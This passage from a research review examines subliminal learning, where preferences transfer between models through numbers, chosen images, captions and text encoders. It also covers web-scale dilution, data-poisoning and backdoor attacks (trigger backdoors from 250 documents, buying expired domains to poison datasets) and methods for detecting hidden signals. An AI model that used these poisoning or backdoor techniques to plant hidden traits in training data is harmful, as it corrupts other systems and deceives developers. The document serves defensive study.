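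The paper is also inconsistent about which model was the teacher. The main text names Qwen3.5-9B, the student's base model, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the appendix is right, the teacher and student had different base models, and a large effect would suggest that the filter missed meaningful content.

### Choosing between near-identical photographs

Visible content is much easier to control in an experiment that doesn't generate pictures. Developers routinely remove near-duplicates from image collections, using software that chooses which copy to keep. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether that choice alone can pass on a preference. The students were vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, so they described pictures and did not draw them.

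Kim and colleagues started with 8,000 photographs and one human-written caption for each, after screening out owls. They made eight versions of every photograph by trimming up to 2% from each edge, changing brightness and contrast by up to 3%, adjusting the red and blue slightly and saving the result with light JPEG compression. They also fine-tuned copies of the model to act as curators. They trained the owl-preferring curators on text-only conversations in which the answer was always "owl", and the neutral curators on conversations in which eight animals came up equally often.

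For each photograph, the curators picked the version that made the human caption most probable. The score of version k is

s(k) = the average over t of log p(cₜ | vₖ, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

where vₖ is the picture, cₜ is the caption's t-th token and p is the probability the curator gives to that token after seeing the picture and the earlier tokens. Kim and colleagues averaged the scores of four curators and kept the version with the highest total. Unlike the score that Magistrali and colleagues used for number lists, this one involves no comparison with a neutral model and never mentions owls, so it's closer to something a developer might use without any thought of animals.

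A fresh copy of the model then learned to caption the chosen pictures. With Qwen3-VL, the owl-loving and neutral curators picked different versions of just under half of the photographs, and with LLaVA-1.5 they differed on less than a quarter. The two training sets were otherwise identical, including the captions and the order of the examples.

The test used 128 text-only questions. Each listed eight animals and asked the model to choose one, for example to guard an imaginary castle. Kim and colleagues ran the comparison with three separate groups of curators, so each percentage below is out of 384 answers. The last column is based on the ratio of the probability of "owl" to the average probability of the other seven animals. It gives the factor by which this ratio was higher in students of the owl-loving curators.

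| Model | "Owl" after neutral selection | "Owl" after owl-loving selection | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.2% | 6.3% | 1.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 6.3% | 7.6% | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28.6% | 39.1% | 1.44 |
| Gemma 4 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 1.38 |

Qwen3-VL answered "owl" 40 more times out of 384, and the other models two to five more times. The factors vary less between models than these counts do because a model normally gives the answer it finds most probable. A modest increase in the probability of "owl" changes that answer only when "owl" is already close to being the most probable, as it was in Qwen3-VL. To see how far two students might differ by chance, Kim and colleagues trained another set of students on the choices of a second group of neutral curators. The two neutral groups typically differed by factors of 1.01 to 1.11, depending on the model. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is the least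 secure because its shift is about two and a half times the difference between its neutral groups.

### Controls, and where the effect stopped

To check whether any reshuffling of the pictures would shift the students' preferences, Kim and colleagues also trained students on random choices that replaced as many pictures as the owl-loving curators had. The students of the owl-loving curators favoured owls more strongly than those trained on random choices in 235 of 240 comparisons, and all five exceptions were in LLaVA-1.5. With new photographs and new curators, Qwen3-VL gave a similar result, a factor of about 1.5.

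Students also shifted towards camels or oak trees when the curators preferred those, though less reliably in Qwen2.5-VL. Curators that preferred Ronald Reagan among eight US presidents raised Reagan's share of Qwen3-VL's answers from 4.2% to 7.8%. The same preference made "Reagan" considerably more probable in Gemma 4, but no Gemma 4 student gave it as an answer.

Nobody knows what the chosen pictures have in common. In both Qwen models, the owl-loving curators tended to pick slightly more compressed versions, so Kim and colleagues made random selections with the same compression levels. These had almost no effect in Qwen3-VL and about a quarter of the original effect in Qwen2.5-VL. A simple classifier given the crop, colour and compression settings could tell which curators had chosen a picture at most 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nobody tested human viewers, but both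 training sets used the same photographs, and a person checking either set would have found ordinary pictures with accurate captions. Of the four experiments, this one provides the strongest evidence of a hidden signal carried by pictures.

Its effect on behaviour is also the weakest. When Kim and colleagues asked for an animal without listing any options, the students of the owl-loving curators did not name owls more often overall. In Qwen3-VL, they named owls 0.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the neutral students. Selection shifted the students' choices among eight given answers, but it did not produce a favourite animal that a user would encounter. Cloud and colleagues' student, by contrast, usually named the owl without a list.

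Curators with a weaker bias had less influence. When only half of the curators' training answers named the owl, the students' shift was smaller in every comparison and failed the researchers' test in all four models. In LLaVA-1.5, diluting the data with an equal number of unselected pictures cut the average effect by more than half and eliminated it for one of the three groups of curators. Longer training on the same pictures strengthened the effect. In Qwen3-VL, quadrupling the training steps on 16,000 pictures raised the factor from about 1.3 to 2.3.

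Transfer failed whenever curator and student were different models. Kim and colleagues tried four such pairs, including the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5. In every pair, the average shift was slightly away from owls. This result is compatible with the faint transfer that Tang and colleagues found between unrelated text models, because selecting photographs has a weak effect even when curator and student are the same model.

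At the very start of training, pictures from the curators with a preference for owls pushed the weights of both LLaVA students in a direction that favoured owls, but the larger student, with 13 billion weights, ended up without the preference. This complicates the usual explanation, because the early push was not enough to transfer the preference. Predicting transfer from a model's first gradient could therefore give false alarms.

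### Passing the preference on through captions

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the students could pass the preference on. The students captioned 7,999 new pictures. The researchers removed any picture with a caption that named one of the eight animals, then trained fresh models on the remaining pictures and captions. The fresh Qwen3-VL models answered "owl" 37.2% of the time, compared with 30.2% for models trained on captions from neutral students, and the shift persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. LLaVA-1.5 met the researchers' criterion the first time but not on the repeat, and Qwen2.5-VL never met it.

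These captions are generated text, and the filter checked them only for animal names, so the second generation may have learned from wording that hinted at owls. In Qwen3-VL, captions written by the original owl-preferring curators multiplied the relative probability of "owl" by several billion, compared with 1.44 for the same curators' choice of pictures. Either a biased model's wording carries much more of a model-specific signal than its choice of pictures does, or the captions contained information about owls that the filter missed. When the first students chose pictures instead of writing captions, the preference did not reliably reach a second generation.

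### Numbers as labels for shapes

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether subliminal learning would affect which of two pictures a student model chose. They trained a teacher model to choose one animal, such as a panda, whenever it was paired with another animal, while a control teacher chose it half the time. They then showed both teachers pictures of one to eight coloured shapes and asked for eight numbers from a range that depended on how many shapes there were. For four shapes, for example, the range was 25 to 49.

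The researchers kept a picture only if both teachers had counted correctly and followed the rules. The two students therefore trained on the same 8,000 pictures with the same instructions, and only the numbers differed. Since a student could not get the preference from the pictures, the experiment tests whether numbers can change a visual preference, not whether pictures can transmit one.

The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each student was given one picture of each of six animals and asked which it would keep or put on a poster. The panda teacher's student chose the panda 40.42% of the time, compared with 30.50% for the control student. Both students could still pick out a named animal almost perfectly in related tests, which suggests that the training had changed their choices rather than their ability to recognise the animals.

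The size of the effect varied, and nobody has explained why. The teacher that produced the panda result always wrote its most probable number. When it chose numbers more randomly, the gain for pandas fell from 9.9 points to 1.6, while the gain for lions stayed between five and six points. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the largest gain was 6.0 points, for dolphins. Preferences for features of faces, such as hats or beards, transferred less well. In one model, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 3.5 points, and some were within the range expected by chance.

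Hatami and colleagues also compared the models' explanations of their choices, after deleting the animals' names from them. On pictures where the panda teacher and both students had made the same choice, the word overlap with the teacher's explanation, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 14.5 for the panda student and 8.8 for the control student. The panda student had evidently picked up some of the teacher's way of writing from the numbers, along with its choice.

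In the panda experiment, the gain grew from 3.2 points with 512 examples to 9.9 with 8,000, but more data did not always help with other models and animals. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. The researchers' margins of error cover variation between test questions but not between repeated training runs of the same student, which matters when effects are only a few points.

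### Numbers that change what a generator draws

An image generator's text encoder, the network that processes the prompt, can also acquire a trait. The text encoder of Qwen-Image 2.1 is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-VL on 100,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a trait such as a preference for cats, then replaced Qwen-Image's original encoder with one of these copies. They changed nothing else in the generator, so any difference in the pictures had to come from how the new encoder represented the prompt.

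| Student's trait | Prompt | Change in share of pictures showing it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
| Cat | "My favorite animal." | +5.7 | 0.0 to 11.5 |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 | 2.1 to 15.2 |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 | 2.6 to 16.7 |
| Lion | "My favorite animal." | +4.7 | 1.0 to 9.4 |
| Tiger | "A predator." | +4.2 | 0.5 to 8.3 |
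| Three colours | Nine prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Four art styles | 16 scenes | +0.8 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Four patterns | 16 scenes | −1.6 | −3.1 to −0.4 |

Several of these prompts already suggest the animal, which makes a small effect easiest to detect. Over a wider set of 15 prompts, the cat students raised the share of cat pictures by 5.3 percentage points. When cat and lion students started from the same prompt and the same noise, each produced more images of its own animal and no more of the other.

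Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. Those students also made the generator draw more cats, even when the prompt asked for a loved animal, though the increase was about half as large as with a cat-loving teacher. When asked in text which animal they loved, they said "cat" 39% of the time, about as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. The students had mostly picked up the subject of cats without the teacher's dislike of them. Dislike did sometimes transfer, since students of teachers that hated crimson rarely named it as their favourite colour. But researchers who test only teachers with a favourite cannot distinguish a preference for something from a general tendency to mention it. Wang and colleagues' banana results have the same limitation.

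The split between animals and colours has a fairly convincing explanation. Blank and colleagues had found that a student trained on text learns something close to a steering vector. Amjith and colleagues measured the average change in their students' activations and added it to every token of a prompt in the original encoder. For cats, this raised the share of cat pictures by 7.2 percentage points, slightly more than the increase in the students.

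To test how the generator responds to changes of this kind, they measured how the encoder's activations change when a prompt says "a crimson dress" instead of "a dress", then added that change in different places. Concentrating it on the word "dress" turned the dress crimson, while spreading it evenly over the whole prompt did very little. Art style similarly depended mainly on the word "picture", but a change spread over the whole prompt was enough to produce a cat or an owl. A student trained on numbers seems to spread its change fairly evenly over the tokens, which can affect the choice of animal but puts too little of the change on the one word that controls the colour.

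The colour students had still changed internally. Their representations of unrelated pictures, such as photographs of scenery and computer-made images of clouds, had moved towards pictures of their colour by about as much as the animal students' representations had moved towards their animal. A developer who checked only the generator's output would conclude that the colours had not transferred. However, a shift inside a model does not mean that its output will change.

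Numbers again carried the trait, and no student model learned from a generated picture. A generator can acquire a bias from a component trained only on text, so checking its training pictures would not be enough.

### How a preference could get through the encoder

The banana student learned from compressed encodings, and latent diffusion models trained the same way lost several watermarks completely. Nobody has shown why a preference would transfer when these watermarks do not, so the following explanation is inference.

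Wang and colleagues froze the encoder, so teacher and student used the same one, and whatever carried the preference must have been present in its encodings. This is less surprising for a preference than it would be for a watermark added to the pixels. Fine-tuning changed the encodings that the teacher generates. The teacher's decoder turned these into pictures, and the student's encoder turned the pictures back into almost the same encodings, because developers train the encoder and decoder to reverse each other. A watermark added to the pixels did not start as an encoding, and it may consist of detail that the encoder discards.

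This does not explain the marks that passed through the encoder but vanished during training. Those results may differ because the experiments measure different things. A watermark test succeeds only if the student reproduces a particular pattern in its own pictures. A preference could transfer without any pattern reappearing, because the training pictures only have to move the student's weights a little towards drawing bananas. The prompt also helps, because "your favorite fruit" leaves the fruit open, as "a cute creature" leaves the animal open, so a small shift in the weights may be enough to change what the student draws.

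Cloud and colleagues' theorem offers some support for this but does not cover the case directly. It assumes that the student imitates the teacher's full output, whereas a student diffusion model learns only from finished pictures.

The encoder also gives a reason for doubt, because it is meant to keep what affects the look of a picture and drop what doesn't. A signal that passed through it is therefore a little more likely to have been visible, such as a colour or a layout. This argument is not decisive, because a very slight warping of the picture and a watermark spread over its coarse structure have both survived latent diffusion training. A useful test would be to pass the teacher's pictures through an unrelated model's encoder and decoder before training the student. If the bananas persisted, the signal would have to be in something that both compression systems preserve.

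### The gap in audio

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with sound. A brief search of preprints in December 2026 found no test of whether a trait passes from one model to another through generated audio. Kim and colleagues list numbers, code, generated images, preference labels and data selection as known routes, but not audio. The existing evidence on sound concerns watermarks and echoes that reappear in a new model, and poisoned recordings that make a speech recogniser mishear one chosen clip, but none of it involves a general preference.

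The experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could fine-tune a music generator to use a violin whenever the prompt names no instrument, collect its output, delete every clip in which a violin can be heard and train a second generator on the rest. They would train a control generator on the same number of clips from an unaltered model. The main difficulty, as in the banana experiment, would be that a generator that favours violins might also favour slow tempos or concert-hall echoes, which an attentive listener could hear.

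## Whether the effect survives in a web-scale training set

The student that came to favour bananas trained on 164 pictures, all made by one biased generator that shared its base model. A web-scale training set contains billions of items made by people and dozens of different generators. Developers filter and resize these items, and often train the new model from random weights. Laboratory experiments omit these complications to make a small effect detectable, so their results are poor estimates of what happens in ordinary training.

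### How much of the web is generated

The best counts are for text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in language models' training sets, for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English ones, then corrected for false alarms and misses. They estimated false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when the web held very little generated text.

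The share varied widely with language and type of site. It was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Among the few hundred sites with the most important links pointing to them, it was 11.6%, compared with 27.5% among the least connected 90% of sites. A developer who favours well-known sources will therefore collect less generated text than the average implies.

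Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a lower estimate, based on 490,000 English pages from the same archive. Pew found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10% of the pages it sampled from July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). The estimates probably differ in part because Visokay and colleagues counted pages that a model had only edited, and adjusted their estimate for AI text the detectors missed. Pew puts the share at 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release, so a developer who trains mostly on recent pages will get a larger share of generated text than one who uses the whole archive.

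These are shares of pages on the web, and developers discard much of a crawl before training. Whether a model picks up a hidden preference also depends on how much of its data came from models that had it. If one company's models had written a third of the generated pages, they would account for about 8% of the crawl, and a flaw in one version of one model would affect only part of that.

The difference between what people upload and what models train on is even larger for music. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet these tracks make up only 1–3% of plays, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. A training set of everything uploaded on a peak day would be half generated, while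 one selected by popularity would contain very little generated music. Checking by ear would not help much, since 97% of the 9,000 people in a survey Deezer commissioned could not tell two generated songs from a real one.

These counts do not cover pictures, and a page written by a person can have a generated illustration. Google's count of watermarked items includes pictures, but people post only some of what they generate. LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures widely used to train image generators, dates from early 2022, before most of today's generators existed. The generated share of a picture set therefore depends heavily on when its developer collected it.

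### What happens when clean data is mixed in

Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested dilution directly. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference almost stopped transferring when a quarter of the student's data came from an unbiased teacher. The biased teacher supplied the other three-quarters, a far larger share than any one generator is likely to contribute to a web crawl. In one model, dilution also weakened the effect of Kim and colleagues' near-duplicate photographs.

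*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports a much smaller number. Vir and Bhatnagar fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on between 100 and 8,000 number sequences from a teacher model that agreed with users' mistakes. At about 250 sequences, the students' rate of such answers jumped to roughly 94%, and it changed little with more. However, every sequence came from the biased teacher, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect survives when such sequences are mixed with other data. The result is also less secure than those of the owl experiments. Vir and Bhatnagar describe removing sequences with numbers such as 666, but not sequences containing words, and GPT-2 is bad at following an instruction to write only numbers, so words may have remained in the training data. They also relied on an automatic measure of similarity to judge the answers.

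Clarke and colleagues found a case in which clean data made the effect stronger. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't, although the original 5,000 lists were now less than 5% of the data.

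Longer training cannot explain this, because a student trained on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still answered in English. Removing the names from all the prompts reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried.

They explain the result with a simple statistical model. In the first training set, the name and the number task always occur together, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which takes up much more of the prompt than a name does, and the test questions do not contain that task. The clean lists contain the task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. If n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, the student shows a fraction L of the teacher's trait when the name appears:

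L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The value of q ranges from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data from the same task. The constants a and c represent training's resistance to attributing the poisoned pattern to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no other data, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples instead leaves L at 3%.

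Experiments support the role of q. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the student never replied in German. When they replaced half, the rate of German replies fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. Most of the web would be unrelated to any particular biased source, so it should act more like the general instructions than the matching clean lists.

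Schrodi and colleagues' result and this one are therefore compatible. Lists from an unbiased teacher contradict the biased ones when there is no trigger, but when there is one, they help the student learn when the trait applies. A web corpus could contain triggers by accident, such as captions that name the generator that made a picture. If one generator drew too many bananas, a later model might learn to do so only when a prompt named that generator. Nobody has reported such a case with generated pictures, but Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 digits and labelled them all 7. The trained network mistook 9.8% of patched digits other than 7 for a 7, and this rose to 60.5% when the training set also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch. Both the patch and the wrong labels were visible,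 so the experiment is evidence about dilution, not hidden signals.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the view that large models are hard to poison. That view came from describing an attack's strength as a percentage of the training set, as researchers usually did until recently, because 0.1% of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each document started with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

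Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The backdoor worked in the largest model even though it trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The results were much the same when they resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In that experiment, at least 1,700 further steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned documents.

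The gibberish was visible to anyone who opened one of the 250 documents, so the experiment tests the effect of dose, not of hidden signals. The figure of 250 also appears in Vir and Bhatnagar's work, but this is a coincidence, since the models, the behaviour and the kind of data all differ.

Adding 250 pictures of bananas to a large training set would not make an image generator favor bananas in general, because the other pictures dilute them. Suppose the set has a million pictures of fruit, 2% of them bananas. The extra 250 raise the share to 2.02%, which will hardly change what the generator draws when asked for "a fruit". But if the captions of those 250 pictures contain a made-up word that appears nowhere else, every picture with that word shows a banana. Adding a billion pictures without the word would not dilute that association.

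Nightshade's results fit this reasoning. The attack targets ordinary words, and it needed more poisoned images when the training set contained more clean images of related things.

Ordinary data may weaken a hidden preference even when its content is unrelated, as pictures of streets are to a preference for bananas. The base model has already been trained to predict ordinary data well, so shifting its weights towards a biased teacher will usually make those predictions slightly worse, and further training on ordinary data will tend to reverse the shift. If so, the strength of the preference would depend on the biased teacher's share of the data, and no fixed number of examples would be enough for every size of dataset. This is an inference from how training works, and an experiment could test it by keeping the number of pictures from the biased teacher fixed while adding more and more unrelated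 ones.

Even with a trigger, a hidden signal seems to need more examples than gibberish does. Clarke and colleagues' student model began to answer in German when about 500 poisoned lists were mixed with 100,000 clean ones. When the poisoned share was very small, adding more clean lists weakened the effect again once a typical training step included no poisoned examples.

### Models that start from different weights

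Developers usually pretrain a new model from random weights, so it does not share starting weights with the generators whose output it trains on. Tang and colleagues found only faint transfer between PolyPythias models with different starting weights. The PolyPythias are small language models that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both.

Three of the released models were supposed to have new starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found that by the first training step their weights exactly matched those of the original Pythia model. To make the comparison, they had to train two replacements. Any test that used the released versions to show that a preference passes between models with different starting weights would in fact have used models with identical weights.

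They also tested OLMo, a family of larger models, and varied the collection of text on which the models had been pretrained:

| OLMo teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |

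Here a shared collection of text helped at least as much as shared starting weights. The students' general language ability barely declined, unlike in the strongest Pythia cases. Their preference rose by only a few points even though all their training data came from one biased teacher, and diluting that data would presumably weaken the effect further. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise finds much weaker transfer between models than within one. Tang and colleagues note that others, including Andrew Draganov and colleagues, have reported preferences passing between model families through ordinary written text.

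The stage of training seems to matter too. Tang and colleagues took copies of one model from 13 points in the second half of its pretraining and used each as both teacher and student. Numbers from a late copy had little effect on an early one, and transfer was generally stronger in students taken from later in pretraining. In a separate test, where students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, copies from 2,000 steps into pretraining acquired almost nothing even from late teachers, and the ability to acquire a preference appeared between 2,000 and 4,000 steps. A biased page may therefore have less effect at the start of pretraining than near the end, when developers often introduce carefully chosen data, some of it generated.

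A model's ability to pass on a trait turned out to be separate from its ability to pick one up. In one set of tests, the smallest Pythia model tested passed a preference for bears to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but picked up little from any of them. Finding that a model cannot pass a trait to a copy of itself therefore does not show that its output is safe for other models.

### Ten generations of owls

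A weak effect could still become important if it built up as each model trained on the previous model's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained words and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the rest. Each new copy then wrote the lists used to train the next. They ran three separate chains this way.

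The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the untouched model never did in 300 answers. Most of the drop came in the first generation, after which the decline slowed. Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's activations had shifted in the direction of the teachers'. This shift shrank by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. If that trend continued, the hundredth generation would still have 45% of the teachers' shift, though extrapolating from ten generations to a hundred is speculative.

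When the researchers removed Qwen's standard introductory text from the test questions, none of the 180 answers from the tenth generation mentioned an owl. The activations had still moved in the teachers' direction on every question, so the preference had not disappeared.

The setup of these chains made the preference more likely to survive. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and the preference did not take hold in a fourth chain, where little got through. Every generation also started from the same base model and trained only on its predecessor's lists. On the web, the next model usually has a different base and trains on the output of many others, and Vo and colleagues call the effect of such mixing an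 open question. Their results don't suggest that a preference would grow by itself. They cite an experiment by Zachary Roe and colleagues in which repeated fine-tuning mostly left seven traits steady or weaker, and the writing got worse for the few traits that grew stronger.

### Who can put data on the web for training

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that an ordinary person could practically poison a web-scale dataset. Large image datasets then circulated as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloaded the images separately. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, and anyone who bought one of those domains could choose what later developers downloaded from it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They also noted that Wikipedia's public snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so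 a vandal could edit a page just before a snapshot and leave editors no time to undo the change.

Dataset maintainers can block the first method by publishing a checksum, a short code computed from each file, so that a substituted picture no longer matches. A checksum does not help if the picture was already biased when the maintainers found it. Material placed where a crawler will find it has also become harder to notice. Visokay and colleagues attribute almost four-fifths of the growth in generated pages to sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and private individuals. A few thousand more generated pages on new domains would not stand out.

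Souly and colleagues' findings changed the estimate of how many examples an attacker needs. A triggered backdoor may need only a few hundred, far fewer than the 40,000 pictures an attacker could place. Spreading a general preference is much harder, because those 40,000 pictures are diluted among 400 million.

### Resizing, deduplication and new captions

Developers process the media they collect, and each step could weaken a hidden signal or add one. Resizing and compression remove fine detail, so they would probably weaken a signal like the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which lay in small differences between versions of the same photograph. They would have less effect on signals spread across the whole picture, such as the generator fingerprints that Livne and colleagues' network could still recognise in degraded pictures.

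Deduplication limits an attacker who posts the same item many times, but it does not stop a biased generator, which makes a new picture every time. Deduplication software must also choose which copy to keep, and Kim and colleagues showed that a biased model making this choice can pass on its preference.

New captions could have the largest effect. Web captions are often useless, so many developers have a model describe each picture and train on those descriptions instead. OpenAI used machine-written captions for 95% of the training examples of DALL-E 3, released in 2023. Recaptioning would remove accidental triggers such as the name of a generator. Clarke and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, standardising features that reveal where data came from, but have not tested it. But recaptioning also means that almost all the text comes from one model, even if the pictures come from millions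 of people and hundreds of generators, so clean data no longer dilutes that model's biases.

### Many generators, one generator or a campaign

How likely a hidden preference is to survive depends on how the generated material reached the training set. In an accidental mixture, transfer is less likely because each generator supplies a small share of the data, most generators have a different base model from the new model, and there is no trigger. The generators' quirks also differ, so they should partly cancel out. The evidence gives little reason to expect one generator's preference for a particular fruit, for example, to survive.

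Patterns that generators share would not cancel out. For example, the preference for generated pictures in Xu and colleagues' search models may come from a signal common to many generators. An ordinary mixture could plausibly steer a model this way, because every generator contributes to the effect.

The laboratory results apply much more directly when one model generates most of the training data, as when a company fine-tunes the next version of its model mainly on the current version's output and both start from the same base model. A set that combines the work of several specialised models may not be safe either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a flaw in the model responsible for one subject could reappear only when users ask about that subject, so general tests might miss it.

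A deliberate campaign, like any single generator, supplies only a small share of the training data, but its organisers can choose a trigger, repeat the attack and tune their material on open models. Souly and colleagues' work makes it credible that a campaign could plant a triggered backdoor even at web scale. A general preference that needs no trigger remains much harder to spread this way.

### Looking outside the laboratory

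All of these experiments used models that researchers trained for the purpose. One system's output can also change the behaviour of released models. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, often introduced itself as ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that its training data included ChatGPT's answers, either picked up from the web or collected deliberately. But those answers often mention ChatGPT by name, so someone reading the data could have predicted the result.

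A hidden signal would be far harder to establish. An investigator would have to know what trait the earlier generator had, find its output in the later model's training set and rule out visible causes. The most convincing test would be to retrain the later model without that output. Few companies publish their training data, and pretraining a large model again can cost many millions of dollars.

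## Detecting and removing hidden signals

A developer can look for a hidden signal in the training data, try to destroy it while processing the files, or look for its effect in the trained model. Each method requires some prior knowledge, such as which model produced the data, what clean data looks like, or which trait to test for. This requirement often limits a method more than its accuracy does.

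### Judging examples one at a time

Most filters examine each training example separately and delete the suspicious ones. Cloud and colleagues' checks of this kind missed the preference for owls, but a list of numbers gives a reader little to interpret. Filters also do poorly on ordinary prose. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes tests by Andrew Draganov and colleagues on written answers that pass a bias between model families. None of the filters reliably removed the bias, even when the researchers specified what it was.

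A bias too small to detect in one answer can be detectable in the average of many. Suppose a bias shifts some measurable property of each answer by a twentieth of its standard deviation. A filter that measures exactly that property in one answer will correctly classify the answer as biased or clean about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Averaging 10,000 answers shrinks the random variation a hundredfold, so the same shift is then five times the standard deviation of the average.

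Whether averaging helps depends on what the developer measures. Hadley and Gultepe ran 512 number lists from a steered teacher and 512 from an unbiased one through the original model. They compared the average activations and found no trace of the teacher's favourite animal. The average gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model, matched the right animal's steering vector in Gemma and, less clearly, in Llama. But the gradients revealed nothing when the teacher had followed an instruction instead of being steered. Even with steered teachers, Hadley and Gultepe doubt that they could have identified the animal without candidate vectors for comparison.

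### Comparing whole datasets

In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced spectral signatures, a method for finding poisoned examples in a classifier's training set. The developer first trains a classifier on the suspect data and records its internal features for every picture with a given label. The developer then subtracts the average of these features, finds the direction in which they vary most, deletes the pictures that lie furthest along it and retrains the classifier. The developer doesn't need a clean dataset, but the poisoned pictures must differ from the others in a consistent way.

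Spectral signatures also need a mixture of clean and poisoned data. If poisoning shifts a share p of the examples by D standard deviations in one direction, it increases the variance in that direction from 1 to 1 + p(1 − p)D². Shifting 5% of the examples by five standard deviations more than doubles the variance, but shifting them by a twentieth of a standard deviation raises it by only about 0.01%. If every example comes from the biased teacher, p is 1 and the variance does not grow. The method would therefore find nothing unusual in a dataset like the one that taught a model to prefer bananas.

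Jürß and Liò avoid this problem by comparing the suspect dataset with clean answers to the same prompts. They use Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If φ(a) is the list for an answer a, the signature of a dataset is

Φ = the average over all prompts q and answers a of [φ(a) − φ(clean answer to q)]

When several clean models are available, the method averages their answers. It then compares the signature with 780 terms from Wikidata, a public database, and lists the 20 closest. Some terms are close to almost every dataset, so the most successful version also subtracts each term's average similarity to a collection of other datasets.

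Jürß and Liò tested datasets from three teachers, with biases about subjects such as Catholicism, New York and Stalin, and counted a success when any of the 20 terms was related to the bias. When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the method identified 97% of the biases, with 7% false alarms. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error and is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score, was 0.83. When the clean answers came from two other models, the method identified 57% of the biases, with 11% false alarms, and the coefficient fell to 0.46. Both results are the best of eight versions compared on the same datasets, so performance on new data would probably be somewhat lower.

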